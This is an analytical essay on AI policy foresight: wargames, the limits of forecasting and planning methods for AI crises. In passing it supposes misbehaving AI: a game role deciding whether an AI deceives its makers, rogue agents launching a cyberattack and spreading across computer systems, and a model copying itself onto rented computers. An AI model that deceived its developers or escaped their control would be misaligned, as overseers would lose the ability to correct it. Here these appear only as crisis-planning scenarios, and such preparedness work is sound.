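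The early games had few rules. Players chose a role, such as a president or the head of a technology company, and tried to bring about the world that person would want. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiated and then chose private and public actions, such as taxing a company, stealing research or signing a treaty. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes using random numbers, and described the new state of the world. At the end, the players learned what had been secret, compared the outcome with their goals and said which of the facilitator's rulings they disagreed with.

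A later version had eight fixed roles: two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. It also had a chart of AI technologies, in which players had to complete the earlier ones before starting on the later ones. Each team had a limited supply of skilled researchers, which it divided among projects, and it rolled one die for every unit of talent on a project to see whether the work succeeded. A score called "world chaos" rose when AI caused harm or distracted governments from other problems. Games have since come in several forms, including a board game for teaching, as CSER's *Intelligence Rising* explains. (CSER is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.)

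The umpire's rulings matter most in free-form games. If the player acting as the American president bans the export of AI chips, the umpire has to decide on the spot whether this delays China by two years or spurs it to build better factories, and every later move builds on that decision. In one three-player game, the final report for 2035 included a population kept content by a universal basic income, an AGI that sources gave between a 25 and a 75 percent chance of being safe, and an unemployment rate of 17.1 percent, which the umpire supplied without an economic model.

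The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise also depends on quick rulings, and can take most of a day. Its roles include the AI systems, so a player has to decide what the AI wants and whether to deceive its makers. The project drew on these games in writing AI 2027, so a resemblance between the games and the published story isn't independent evidence for either.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much shorter, at two hours. Ten to 16 people, with no preparation, play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator leads the discussion as the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players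 learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players' recommendations in the first turn don't affect the events of the second, so the exercise is closer to a structured discussion than to a game with winners.

### Who played, and what kept happening

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four RAND runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group of 12 included a single official, while another consisted entirely of officials. A further *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario about an AI-designed virus, which had 119 participants over ten runs. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations in total for policy makers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

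In all four runs of the cyberattack scenario, the players argued about who was behind the attack, because the two possibilities called for incompatible responses. They wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to shut down networks if an AI was acting alone. They also looked for actions that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

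*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a different scenario, called Two Moonshots. China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has achieved AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The recommendations followed from what people already believed about AGI, which suggests that two hours of play mostly revealed their opinions, though nobody measured whether it changed them.

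*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players often raced each other to build more powerful AI. They used cyber attacks and espionage to catch up, and negotiated international agreements that tended to be fragile. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

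The facilitators also believed that the game changed how players thought about AI, but this was only their impression. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a study of the participants was forthcoming. Neither they nor RAND's researchers report asking players months later what they had decided differently, and the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published such a follow-up either. Avin and colleagues did find that most players wanted to play again, but this is little evidence that they learned from the game.

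### Why the outcome of a game is weak evidence about the world

Games can't validate fears of a reckless AI race, because their designers have already decided much of what can happen. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nonetheless reported that the Intelligence Rising games had done so. A game with two rival governments, two rival companies and a scarce supply of researchers will produce a lot of rivalry. In one simplified AI race game, everyone loses if somebody builds a transformative technology without enough safety measures, so players who conclude from it that racing is dangerous are only restating the game's rules.

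Playing more games doesn't solve this problem. Forty-three games give a fairly good idea of what happens in Intelligence Rising, but if the rules make treaties too easy to break, that flaw affects all 43. RAND's findings about preparation have a similar problem. The researchers ran the exercises to find out which capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis, and their notetakers listened for these, so it is not surprising that the players wanted more capabilities and a plan.

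The choice of players matters too. People who accept an invitation to spend an afternoon on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than the average official, and they may behave differently from the people they portray. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but knew much less about the head of an AI laboratory. Games also compress time, and a turn that covers two years leaves little room for the court cases, budget rounds and staff objections that slow a real government down.

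Even a realistic game would be one path among very many and, like any long story, unlikely to come true as a whole. Avin and colleagues also told players that about one action in ten should be something they thought only 10 percent likely. This is sensible because unlikely things do happen, but it makes the exact course of a game even less probable.

There is some evidence that role-play can help with prediction. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the parties to real conflicts had decided. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and negotiated were much more accurate. However, the researchers could check these forecasts because the conflicts had already ended, and the parties were people with fairly clear aims. Neither can yet be said of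 a game in which one party is a superintelligence.

Girven, who works on RAND's series, describes its reports as part of a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. That description is fair as long as the reports are used as evidence about the people. A game can show that two officials who both want to be "tough" mean incompatible things, or that nobody in the room knows who would make a decision. A single run may be enough to show this, since a gap in a plan is real even if the scenario that exposed it is unlikely. For example, in every run of the cyberattack scenario, the players asked whether the American government could shut down particular robots, vehicles and industrial systems without shutting down all of them. Officials can ask the companies that operate these systems, and the answer will also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack.

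## Why do decision makers so often ignore forecasts?

A forecast or a question raised in a role-play exercise helps with a decision only if at least one possible answer would change what the decision maker does.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a ministry can spend 10 on a safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100. It thinks the loss is 8 percent likely, so its expected loss without the safeguard is 8. Since that is less than 10, the ministry doesn't buy the safeguard. A team then offers a forecast that is equally likely to come out at 4 or 12 percent.

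| Forecast | What the ministry does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | Goes without the safeguard | 4 |
| 12 percent | Buys the safeguard | 10 |

The forecast lowers the average cost from 8 to 7, so it is worth 1. If the forecast could only be 7 or 9 percent, the ministry would go without the safeguard either way. Its average cost would still be 8, and the forecast would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

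The tipping point is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents, which here is 10 percent. It differs between decision makers. If the safeguard cost 8.5, the ministry would buy it at 9 percent but not at 7, so the previously worthless forecast would be worth 0.5 × (9 − 8.5), or 0.25. If the safeguard cost 15, neither forecast would be worth anything.

Brier scores don't measure how useful a forecast is for a decision. Forecasting 4 percent in some cases and 12 percent in others improves the expected score by only 0.0016 compared with answering 8 percent every time. Open Philanthropy's staff separated likely from unlikely events well enough to improve their score by 0.037, about 23 times as much. But a prediction about a grant has no value for the funding decision if the foundation would make the grant whatever probability the investigator wrote down.

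Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools called for "action-guiding" forecasts. It gave an example of a change that usually isn't action-guiding, a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45 to 60 percent. Even if the election matters a great deal, most organisations would do the same thing at either figure.

Many real choices are less all-or-nothing. A health ministry can store a few more doses of vaccine for each extra percentage point of risk, so even small changes in a forecast have some value. But forecasters still need to know what the choice is. *Help The Unjournal prioritize AI economics and governance research* lists results from a forecasting tournament on farm animals, such as a 3 percent chance for a bill called the Save Our Bacon Act, and then asks readers which forecast would change a grant, campaign or policy. Asking that before anyone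 made the forecasts would have been more efficient.

### How little American intelligence used its own forecasts

From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies had a prediction market on their classified network. Staff traded contracts that paid out in points if an event happened, so a contract's price served as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*).

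To find out why, they interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these projects. They asked how new forecasting schemes could get past the research stage, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts and no office being responsible for them. Fifty-six percent pointed to decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst had assumed that the forecasters were "people who were bored" and had no real job. Only 8 percent mentioned that the systems were hard to use, and 8 percent that people distrusted a method whose workings they couldn't see.

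These percentages are rough. Many interviewees came through contacts in forecasting projects, and an answer counted towards an obstacle if any one of the three researchers saw a connection. Samotin and colleagues also acknowledge that the interviewees may be wrong about the causes.

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, thinks such explanations flatter forecasters because they blame everyone else. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he writes that leaders often come to him eager to set up a market or tournament, and he nearly always advises against it. If he is right, leaders' lack of interest can't be the whole problem. Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) also advises most companies against internal markets, but expresses much more confidence that they fail to catch on than in any particular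 explanation for it.

### Questions nobody in charge asked

The Swift Centre, where Story later worked, makes forecasts for organisations facing decisions. Its director, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, argued in a 2026 essay that forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of a question and far less time finding out what officials need to know. Senior officials often can't say which risks they should be watching. People who had built AI forecasting tools told the director that users wanted help finding the right questions more than a probability.

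Story explains why tournaments make this worse. Participants want a fair game and questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. An official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea and what to do about it. Organisers need to keep their participants, so they drift towards the first kind of question. Forecasters in a tournament also answer only the questions they are given, so they can't warn anyone about a danger that nobody has thought of.

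Google's second internal prediction market ran into this problem. Dan Schwarz, who built the market, helped run a contest on it in 2022 about large language models. Players forecast, for example, whether Google would add such a model to Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's executives scrambled to respond. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Schwarz admits that the executives would have wanted forecasts about competitors, such as whether Microsoft would add a model to Outlook. His admission is fairly strong evidence because he had good reason to defend the project.

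Story has other objections to internal tournaments. They normally cost at least six figures, including prizes, a platform and question writers' time. Few employees enjoy forecasting, so a small organisation will struggle to find enough players. Most of what the organisation learns is about the players, such as who is well calibrated, so a tournament is a good way to recruit forecasters but an expensive way to answer a question. He makes an exception for subjects where people have strong reasons to mislead, such as a disease outbreak, because penalties for being wrong discourage this. He prefers a panel of proven forecasters who explain their thinking about one large topic. The Swift Centre offers such panels, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his objections don't depend on it.

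### When decision makers choose the questions

A natural remedy is to let decision makers choose the questions, and a Czech project called FORPOL tried this. From October 2022 to March 2023, the Prague think tank Czech Priorities and Metaculus ran a tournament of 54 questions, nearly all of which they developed with 16 public institutions and ministry departments. Each partner picked its topics, attended a workshop to turn them into exact questions, and received a report with the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. An average of 72 people forecast each question.

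Only a few of the partners acted on the reports. One report was relevant to the redesign of the Czech debt relief process, and another helped the Slovak finance ministry check its own estimates of extreme outcomes for the European economy. Other partners said they had used the results somewhere in their policy work, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of this.

Finding willing officials was less of a problem than giving them a reason to act on the answer, which they usually lacked when they chose a topic because it was generally useful or supported a case they were already making. Czech Priorities also saw a risk that partners would turn against forecasting if they spent a lot of time developing good questions they couldn't act on at that moment. Without active steering, nearly every question would have been long-term. Nobody could have scored those questions during the tournament,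 and they would have given officials less reason to act soon. Forecasters were also losing interest, and the number active each week fell from about 160 to 40.

The organisation's best example is an earlier forecast, made quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Widely circulated estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of 2022. Czech Priorities used its forecasters' answers to build two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, into a study of how to integrate the newcomers. Several ministries used the study to plan support for housing, schools and jobs. More than 430,000 people came. The account doesn't show what the ministries would have done otherwise, but a tenfold difference in the number of refugees would presumably change how many school places a government plans for. The forecast also arrived while officials were making those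 plans, as part of a study they wanted anyway.

### Forecasts with no action attached

Decision makers can ignore a forecast because it doesn't match any action available to them, as a study of American water managers shows. By the late 1990s, scientists could predict whether the coming months would be wetter or drier, and warmer or cooler, than usual. For regions covering several states, they were right slightly more than half the time. They expected water managers to be eager users, but most weren't. *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) draws on more than 120 interviews in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area to explain why.

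Contracts, water rights and regulations left the managers with little freedom to respond. Water suppliers saw little use for the forecasts in their own work but were sure that hydroelectric companies could use them. The hydroelectric companies described their own legal limits and recommended the forecasts to emergency managers, who thought that farmers with irrigated land would benefit. The farmers already used seasonal forecasts and wanted at least five years of evidence that the new ones were better.

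The forecasts also covered the wrong periods and places. Managers needed to know about the next few hours or days to run pumps and reservoirs, and about the next 20 years or more to plan new infrastructure. A forecast for the coming season helped with neither. A forecast for several states didn't help a manager in a region where it can rain in one canyon and stay dry in the next. One agency paid a contractor for weather forecasts that arrived every Friday at four o'clock, in time to plan the weekend's staffing, although they were based on the government's free forecasts and a manager there doubted that they were more accurate.

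### Numbers that don't reach the minister

Even a forecast that bears on a decision may be cut before the decision maker sees it. According to the Swift Centre's director, if a British official puts a percentage into a paper for a secretary of state, the minister's private office or a senior official is likely to send the paper back as too technical. Some ministers the director worked with couldn't read a graph properly. Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said policy makers found probabilities too "wonky" or "squishy". These accounts are all personal experience and don't show how often officials cut percentages.

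However, a forecast can still have influence when the number is left out. Rayner and colleagues met an emergency manager who rewrote climate forecasts to fit local conditions and sent a daily summary to coworkers, most of whom didn't know they were using forecasts. They concluded that outside scientific information rarely influences an organisation unless it fits into the usual reports so smoothly that readers can barely tell where it came from. The Swift Centre's director likewise counts a better-reasoned memo as a success even if it contains no probabilities. The director also thinks the most useful moment comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart.

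Counting citations, as people did for the intelligence market, therefore probably misses some uses of forecasts. Influence also becomes easier to claim and harder to disprove, because outsiders can't score a forecast that the memo leaves out.

### Fear of blame

The water managers usually said they ignored the forecasts because the forecasts were unreliable, but only one person in the study had direct information about their accuracy. Several wanted at least 90 percent confidence and couldn't explain why. In the simple safeguard example, waiting for 90 percent confidence would make sense only if the precaution cost 90 percent as much as the loss it prevented.

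Rayner and colleagues found a better explanation in how the managers expected others to treat them. Water agencies try to avoid public attention and measure their success partly by the absence of angry customers.

| | Established procedure | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| Bad outcome | Some attention, soon forgotten | "Heads will roll" |

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a manager gets 1 unit of blame for a failure if they followed the usual procedure and 10 if they tried something new. Using a forecast that cuts the chance of failure from 8 to 4 percent is clearly good for the public, but it raises the manager's expected blame from 0.08 to 0.4 units. The new method would have to cut the chance of failure to below 0.8 percent to be safer for the manager's career.

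The same fear can make people act on a weak forecast. When the 1997 El Niño threatened California with severe storms, emergency managers who had said they needed proof of accuracy put out sandbags in response to public concern. Rayner and colleagues conclude that when a disaster seems possible, managers will act on a probability as low as 50 percent because they don't want to be accused of ignoring a warning. Acting may also be sensible, since sandbags cost little compared with flood damage.

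Some people would rather have a less accurate forecast, or none. A construction manager in California had to take extra steps against erosion whenever forecasters predicted a storm, which badly disrupted the building schedule. Nobody blamed him if a storm came without warning, so he preferred less accurate forecasts. One interviewee thought middle managers in intelligence feared that numerical forecasts would create a record of their mistakes.

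Managers may also have little to gain from accuracy. Schwarz offered to improve the forecasts that Google used to buy computers, power and land for data centres. An error in these forecasts could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, but the managers stood to gain little from greater accuracy. Their incentives were to make the forecasting process transparent and easy to adjust.

There are exceptions. According to one of the founders of Google's first prediction market, in the market's early years the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a particular senior executive, and the market gave it a very low chance of meeting the next deadline. The betting embarrassed the leadership into making some hard decisions, and they completed the hire on time. If the story is accurate, a clear public forecast can sometimes get executives to act.

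### Confidential material

Outside forecasters often can't see the documents a decision depends on. A government's threat reports, a company's test results and the terms of an unfinished treaty may matter more than anything in the news. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, has heard that decision makers particularly want forecasts that take account of their confidential files. He hopes AI systems will make this possible, because a policy researcher could give the files to an AI forecaster without showing them to a crowd of human forecasters.

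Bringing forecasters in-house doesn't always solve the problem, because organisations also keep secrets from their own staff. Before he built Google's second prediction market, Schwarz tried to start one at the self-driving car company Waymo, where different divisions could see different safety data. One vice president agreed that the forecasts would help the divisions share what they knew, but objected because his division was trying to restrict that information.

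The intelligence community's prediction market is the clearest evidence that access isn't enough to get forecasts used. It ran on a classified network and its forecasters had security clearance, but analysts still hardly cited it. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues a view on future platforms, only three wanted one that was entirely classified. Half preferred an unclassified platform, which would be easier to share and could draw on more people.

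### Should philanthropists stop paying for forecasting?

Much of the recent money for forecasting came from effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, estimates that they have spent close to $100 million on it without any clear sign of better decisions. People who fund other causes, he writes, can point to hens living outside cages or lives saved from malaria. He thinks funders may reasonably support work that is unlikely to succeed, but should stop when it doesn't. He suspects that they continue because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. Abramovitch was the top forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he would gain standing if people found forecasting useful.

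The $100 million is a rough figure. The Swift Centre pointed out that it had not received the millions Abramovitch attributed to it, and he agreed to correct this. A commenter estimated that AI-related philanthropy spends perhaps $10 million a year on forecasting, and thought even this must include projects such as AI 2027 and METR. The definition of forecasting affects estimates of both spending and benefits, so anyone who credits forecasting with the influence of AI 2027 should also count what that project cost.

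Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders, was already winding down its Forecasting Fund in February 2026 and lists it as inactive since 30 March. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. It doesn't explain the decision in its notices, so the closure is weak evidence about whether forecasting works.

Rosenberg, replying in the comments on Abramovitch's post, agreed with many of the criticisms and said that forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped. But he said that the Forecasting Research Institute had informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British agencies, though he could not share most of the details.

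Rosenberg's best public example involves Coefficient Giving itself. Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament indicated that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. He says these results partly inspired the foundation to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and that its public announcement cites the tournament. The example links a forecast to a funding decision, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting benchmarks were any better, or that the foundation would not have funded them anyway.

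Rosenberg also thinks Abramovitch uses the wrong comparison. Think tanks and organisations that publish statistics have a wide, indirect influence that is hard to measure, and few people expect them to count lives saved. That is a fair point about the standard of proof, but it doesn't show that any of these organisations is worth its budget. Their influence can also be harmful. One critic argued that the institute might have made AI companies' policies worse, because the superforecasters in its tournament gave AI only a small chance of causing extinction. Rosenberg answered that the work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. But he accepts that both groups have often underestimated AI progress, so a company that relied on their forecasts of AI's abilities could have prepared too late.

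### Twenty years of selling forecasting platforms

Adam Siegel, who has sold internal forecasting platforms since 2006, agrees with Abramovitch that it is hard to name decisions that forecasts improved, but disagrees about why. His two companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. By his count, clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the software was poor or the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He has watched organisations ignore accurate forecasts about product launches, budgets and competitors because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

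This is the broadest experience of anyone in the dispute, and it suggests that paying for more accuracy is a poor use of money. But it comes from a seller's own records, and sellers have a reason to blame their customers' culture before their product. Siegel's figures would look the same if Story were right. A client who cancels because nobody used the forecasts may have had timid leaders, or may have received accurate answers to questions that didn't matter. To tell these apart, someone would have to check what each leader could have done differently and whether the forecast could have been high or low enough to justify doing it.

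Siegel also defends some of the spending. Selling forecasts to the US government requires introductions from former senior officials and then months of contract negotiations, so an $8 million grant goes less far than it seems. The Swift Centre's director would reply that the money went to the wrong things. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were interested in the director's workshops, but the director couldn't find funding for them, while platforms and research reports received tens of millions. Both Siegel and the director help organisations use forecasts for a living, and both conclude that this work should get more money.

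Another reply came from a superforecaster who works at Founders Pledge, a charity that has funded several forecasting projects. He doubts that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63 percent than to one of 65 percent, and thinks further gains in calibration aren't worth paying for. But he says it is too early to judge the field, and that the main benefit may come from the work behind a forecast, such as finding useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. He may well be right, but then funders should ask whether a well-run meeting would provide the same benefit for less money.

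### What confidentiality hides

Abramovitch has shown that there is little public evidence of better decisions for the money spent. Better decisions may still exist, since Rosenberg is right that governments and AI companies rarely publish the advice they receive. But the public evidence would look much the same whether the confidential work had changed several important safety policies or executives had read it and done what they already intended.

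To judge the institute's impact, outsiders would need more than a list of the companies involved. As with OpenAI's units, they would need a before-and-after record of each company's plans, including the cases in which nothing changed, since an organisation defending its budget will naturally remember its successes. Rosenberg says the institute has shared details of its impact with its funders and asked them to judge its value. That is better than no scrutiny, and funders have good reason to stop paying for work that fails, but they are also judging grants they chose to make.

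Researchers can test part of the question without access to confidential information. The economist Eva Vivalt, who helps run a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, said in the same discussion that she was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. The trial could show whether people who receive a forecast act differently from similar people who don't, though it can't reveal what happened inside an AI company.

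## How can forecasts and scenarios be turned into plans?

A health ministry that has scenarios and forecasts about DNA synthesis still has to decide what to fund and when. Planners have several procedures for using them to make these decisions. The procedures differ mainly in what the ministry needs at the start, which may be a draft plan, a goal, a set of options with rough costs, or only a list of things that could go wrong.

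### Stress-testing a plan

Stress-testing means taking a draft plan and working out how it would fare in each scenario. It is one of six steps that GO-Science gives departments for using its AI scenarios:

1. Ask how the team would meet its objectives in this scenario, and what would become easier or harder.
2. Plan how to tell whether the world is moving towards it, including what to measure.
3. Test the plan against every scenario, and note which changes to it keep coming up.
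4. Consider which scenario is best for Britain or for the team's objective, and how the team could help bring it about.
5. Discuss how people elsewhere, such as foreign officials or citizens, would read the scenarios.
6. Identify the good and bad parts of each scenario, and whether the proposal makes any of them more likely.

Suppose the ministry's draft plan is a law requiring safety checks inside benchtop DNA machines. The law works well if laboratories switch to new machines. It achieves little if the large suppliers keep the market, because most DNA is then still ordered by mail. If laboratories buy second-hand machines from abroad, it fails unless customs officers can enforce it. Extending the law to cover mail-order DNA would make it useful however the market develops, and officials can make that change now. An amendment like this is usually more useful than a verdict that the plan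 passed or failed.

GO-Science also suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy fails when people expected it to work, a trend stops when they expected it to continue, or something happens that they didn't expect. In one of its examples, governments and AI companies agree on safety checks, but the checks fail because nobody can test a general system for every possible use.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the AI scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, kept the three scenarios in which that happens, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry about the results. This approach suits a department worried about being overwhelmed by AI, but it left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the scenarios in which progress slows. The exercise was therefore unlikely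 to expose plans that depend on AI succeeding. For example, a health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected software to replace them would be in most trouble if progress slowed.

### Working backwards from a chosen future

Backcasting starts with a future the organisation wants and works back to the present. GO-Science's scenarios leave out British government action, and backcasting is one way for officials to add it.

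Suppose the ministry wants every benchtop DNA machine in the country to refuse dangerous sequences by the end of 2030. Owners would need most of 2029 and 2030 to update or replace old machines, so the law should take effect by the start of 2029. Manufacturers need a technical standard before they can comply, so the standard should be ready about a year before the law takes effect. If writing it takes a year, the ministry has to appoint the group that writes it almost immediately. Working backwards from the 2030 goal gives the ministry a deadline for each step and shows that the standard is more urgent than the law.

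The planner then sorts the steps by who controls them. The ministry can appoint a group and draft a law, and it can influence an international standard, but it can do very little about the price of machines.

Daniel Kokotajlo criticises writers who choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. His complaint doesn't apply in the same way to a backcast, because a plan is supposed to aim at something, but wishful thinking can still go unnoticed in the steps that other people have to take. If the ministry wrote a probability beside each step, it would see where it most needs an alternative.

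### Robust decision making and regret

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND for problems in which people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts first write down the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, a model of how the two combine to produce results, and the measures each party would use to judge those results. A computer then runs each candidate plan through hundreds or millions of combinations of assumptions. The analysts look for combinations in which a promising plan does badly, change the plan to cope with them, and run everything again. They prefer plans that can adapt as events unfold, and they aim for one that does reasonably well in almost all the combinations rather than the best plan for the most likely future.

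One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given scenario than the best plan for that scenario. The table gives invented costs for three plans, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Mild future | Middling future | Severe future | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |
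| Prepare in stages | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |

In the middling future, preparing in stages costs the least, at 20. Waiting costs 40, so its regret is 20. Staged preparation is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds 15. Officials could adopt it even if they disagree about how likely each future is.

They would sometimes pay too much for that agreement. Suppose only the mild and severe futures are possible, and the severe one has probability p. The expected costs are

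waiting: 100p

staged preparation: 10(1 − p) + 45p = 10 + 35p

Waiting costs less on average than staged preparation when 100p is less than 10 + 35p, or when p is below 10/65, about 15 percent. At 5 percent, waiting costs 5 on average and staged preparation costs 11.75. Full preparation has the lowest average cost when p is above about 57 percent. The regret figures are the same at all these probabilities, so a ministry with good evidence about p would ignore that evidence if it looked only at regret.

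Larger losses lower the tipping point. If waiting led to a loss of 10,000 in the severe future instead of 100, staged preparation would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. With these invented losses, both would choose to prepare. The calculation assumes that preparation would limit the loss to 45, but people who doubt the danger are often also sceptical that preparation would work.

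Choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret also has a weakness, because adding a plan nobody wants can change which one is chosen. Suppose someone proposes an emergency stockpile that costs 60 in the mild and middling futures but only 10 in the severe one. The lowest cost in the severe future is now 10, so the regret of staged preparation there rises from 15 to 35. The stockpile has a worst regret of 60, so it is not chosen. Full preparation still has a worst regret of 30 and now replaces staged preparation as the choice, although neither plan has changed. Analysts should therefore check whether their preferred plan is still chosen when they add or remove options.

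### Listing what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning is useful when nobody can estimate even roughly what each possible future would cost. Armed forces and emergency agencies use it to work out what they must be able to do in many different crises, instead of preparing in detail for the most likely one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it didn't allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that governments should use capability-based planning for AI crises, and they set out a three-stage method.

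The team started with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each class has three axes, chosen in advance, with two possible values each. For loss of control, one axis is whether AI has begun to improve itself. The team looked for scenarios for every combination of values, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. When several scenarios fitted a combination, it chose the most severe.

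They then list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. Raters judge every capability against every scenario by answering three yes-or-no questions:

- Does it meet a need that this scenario creates?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Without estimating how likely it is, planners can imagine, for example, that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether that agency could legally order the machines shut down.

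The last stage is to apply a decision rule to the ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which the capability would change the course of the crisis, and another is limited to scenarios that threaten human survival.

The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on these before agreeing how much risk it will accept, for example by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis. Raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail.

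Some of the agreement between the rules is to be expected, because four of the five set the same minimum for effectiveness, a score of 2 out of 3. They differ in their other conditions, such as limited side effects or the lack of a substitute. The fifth rule requires the top score and gives a very different ranking. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing systems already in use met it in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment helps a great deal in fewer of them, so a government with money for only one would still have to decide which it preferred.

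The method doesn't fully avoid probabilities either. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when every scenario has equal weight, the importance assigned to each capability depends on which scenarios are in the library. They also found that their scenarios fit GO-Science's Take-Off better than Slow Burn. And because the ratings leave out what each capability would cost to build, they can be used to rank capabilities but not to divide a budget among them.

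The list may matter more as new laws take effect. The EU's AI Act has required reports of serious AI incidents since August 2026, and California has had its own law since January. Such laws depend on somebody in government being able to make use of a report when it arrives.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Capability-based planning identifies which capabilities an organisation needs but not when to pay for them, and a staged plan needs a rule for when to start the next stage. That rule can be a trigger, which is the value of an indicator at which the organisation has agreed to act or reassess.

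Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments that assume AGI is far away revisit that assumption if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also recommend using different types of trigger for different policies. Security measures should depend on a model's demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, although governments need years to build the programmes that would deliver it. Research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts.

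Both of the proposed triggers need resolution criteria. In early 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, but they reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 1.5 hours, so the date on which AI can do "multiweek" projects depends heavily on the success rate required. The 50 percent mark is even more open to argument. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May, while people still chose most of the research, so officials could claim or deny that AI had passed the mark depending on whether they wanted to reassess.

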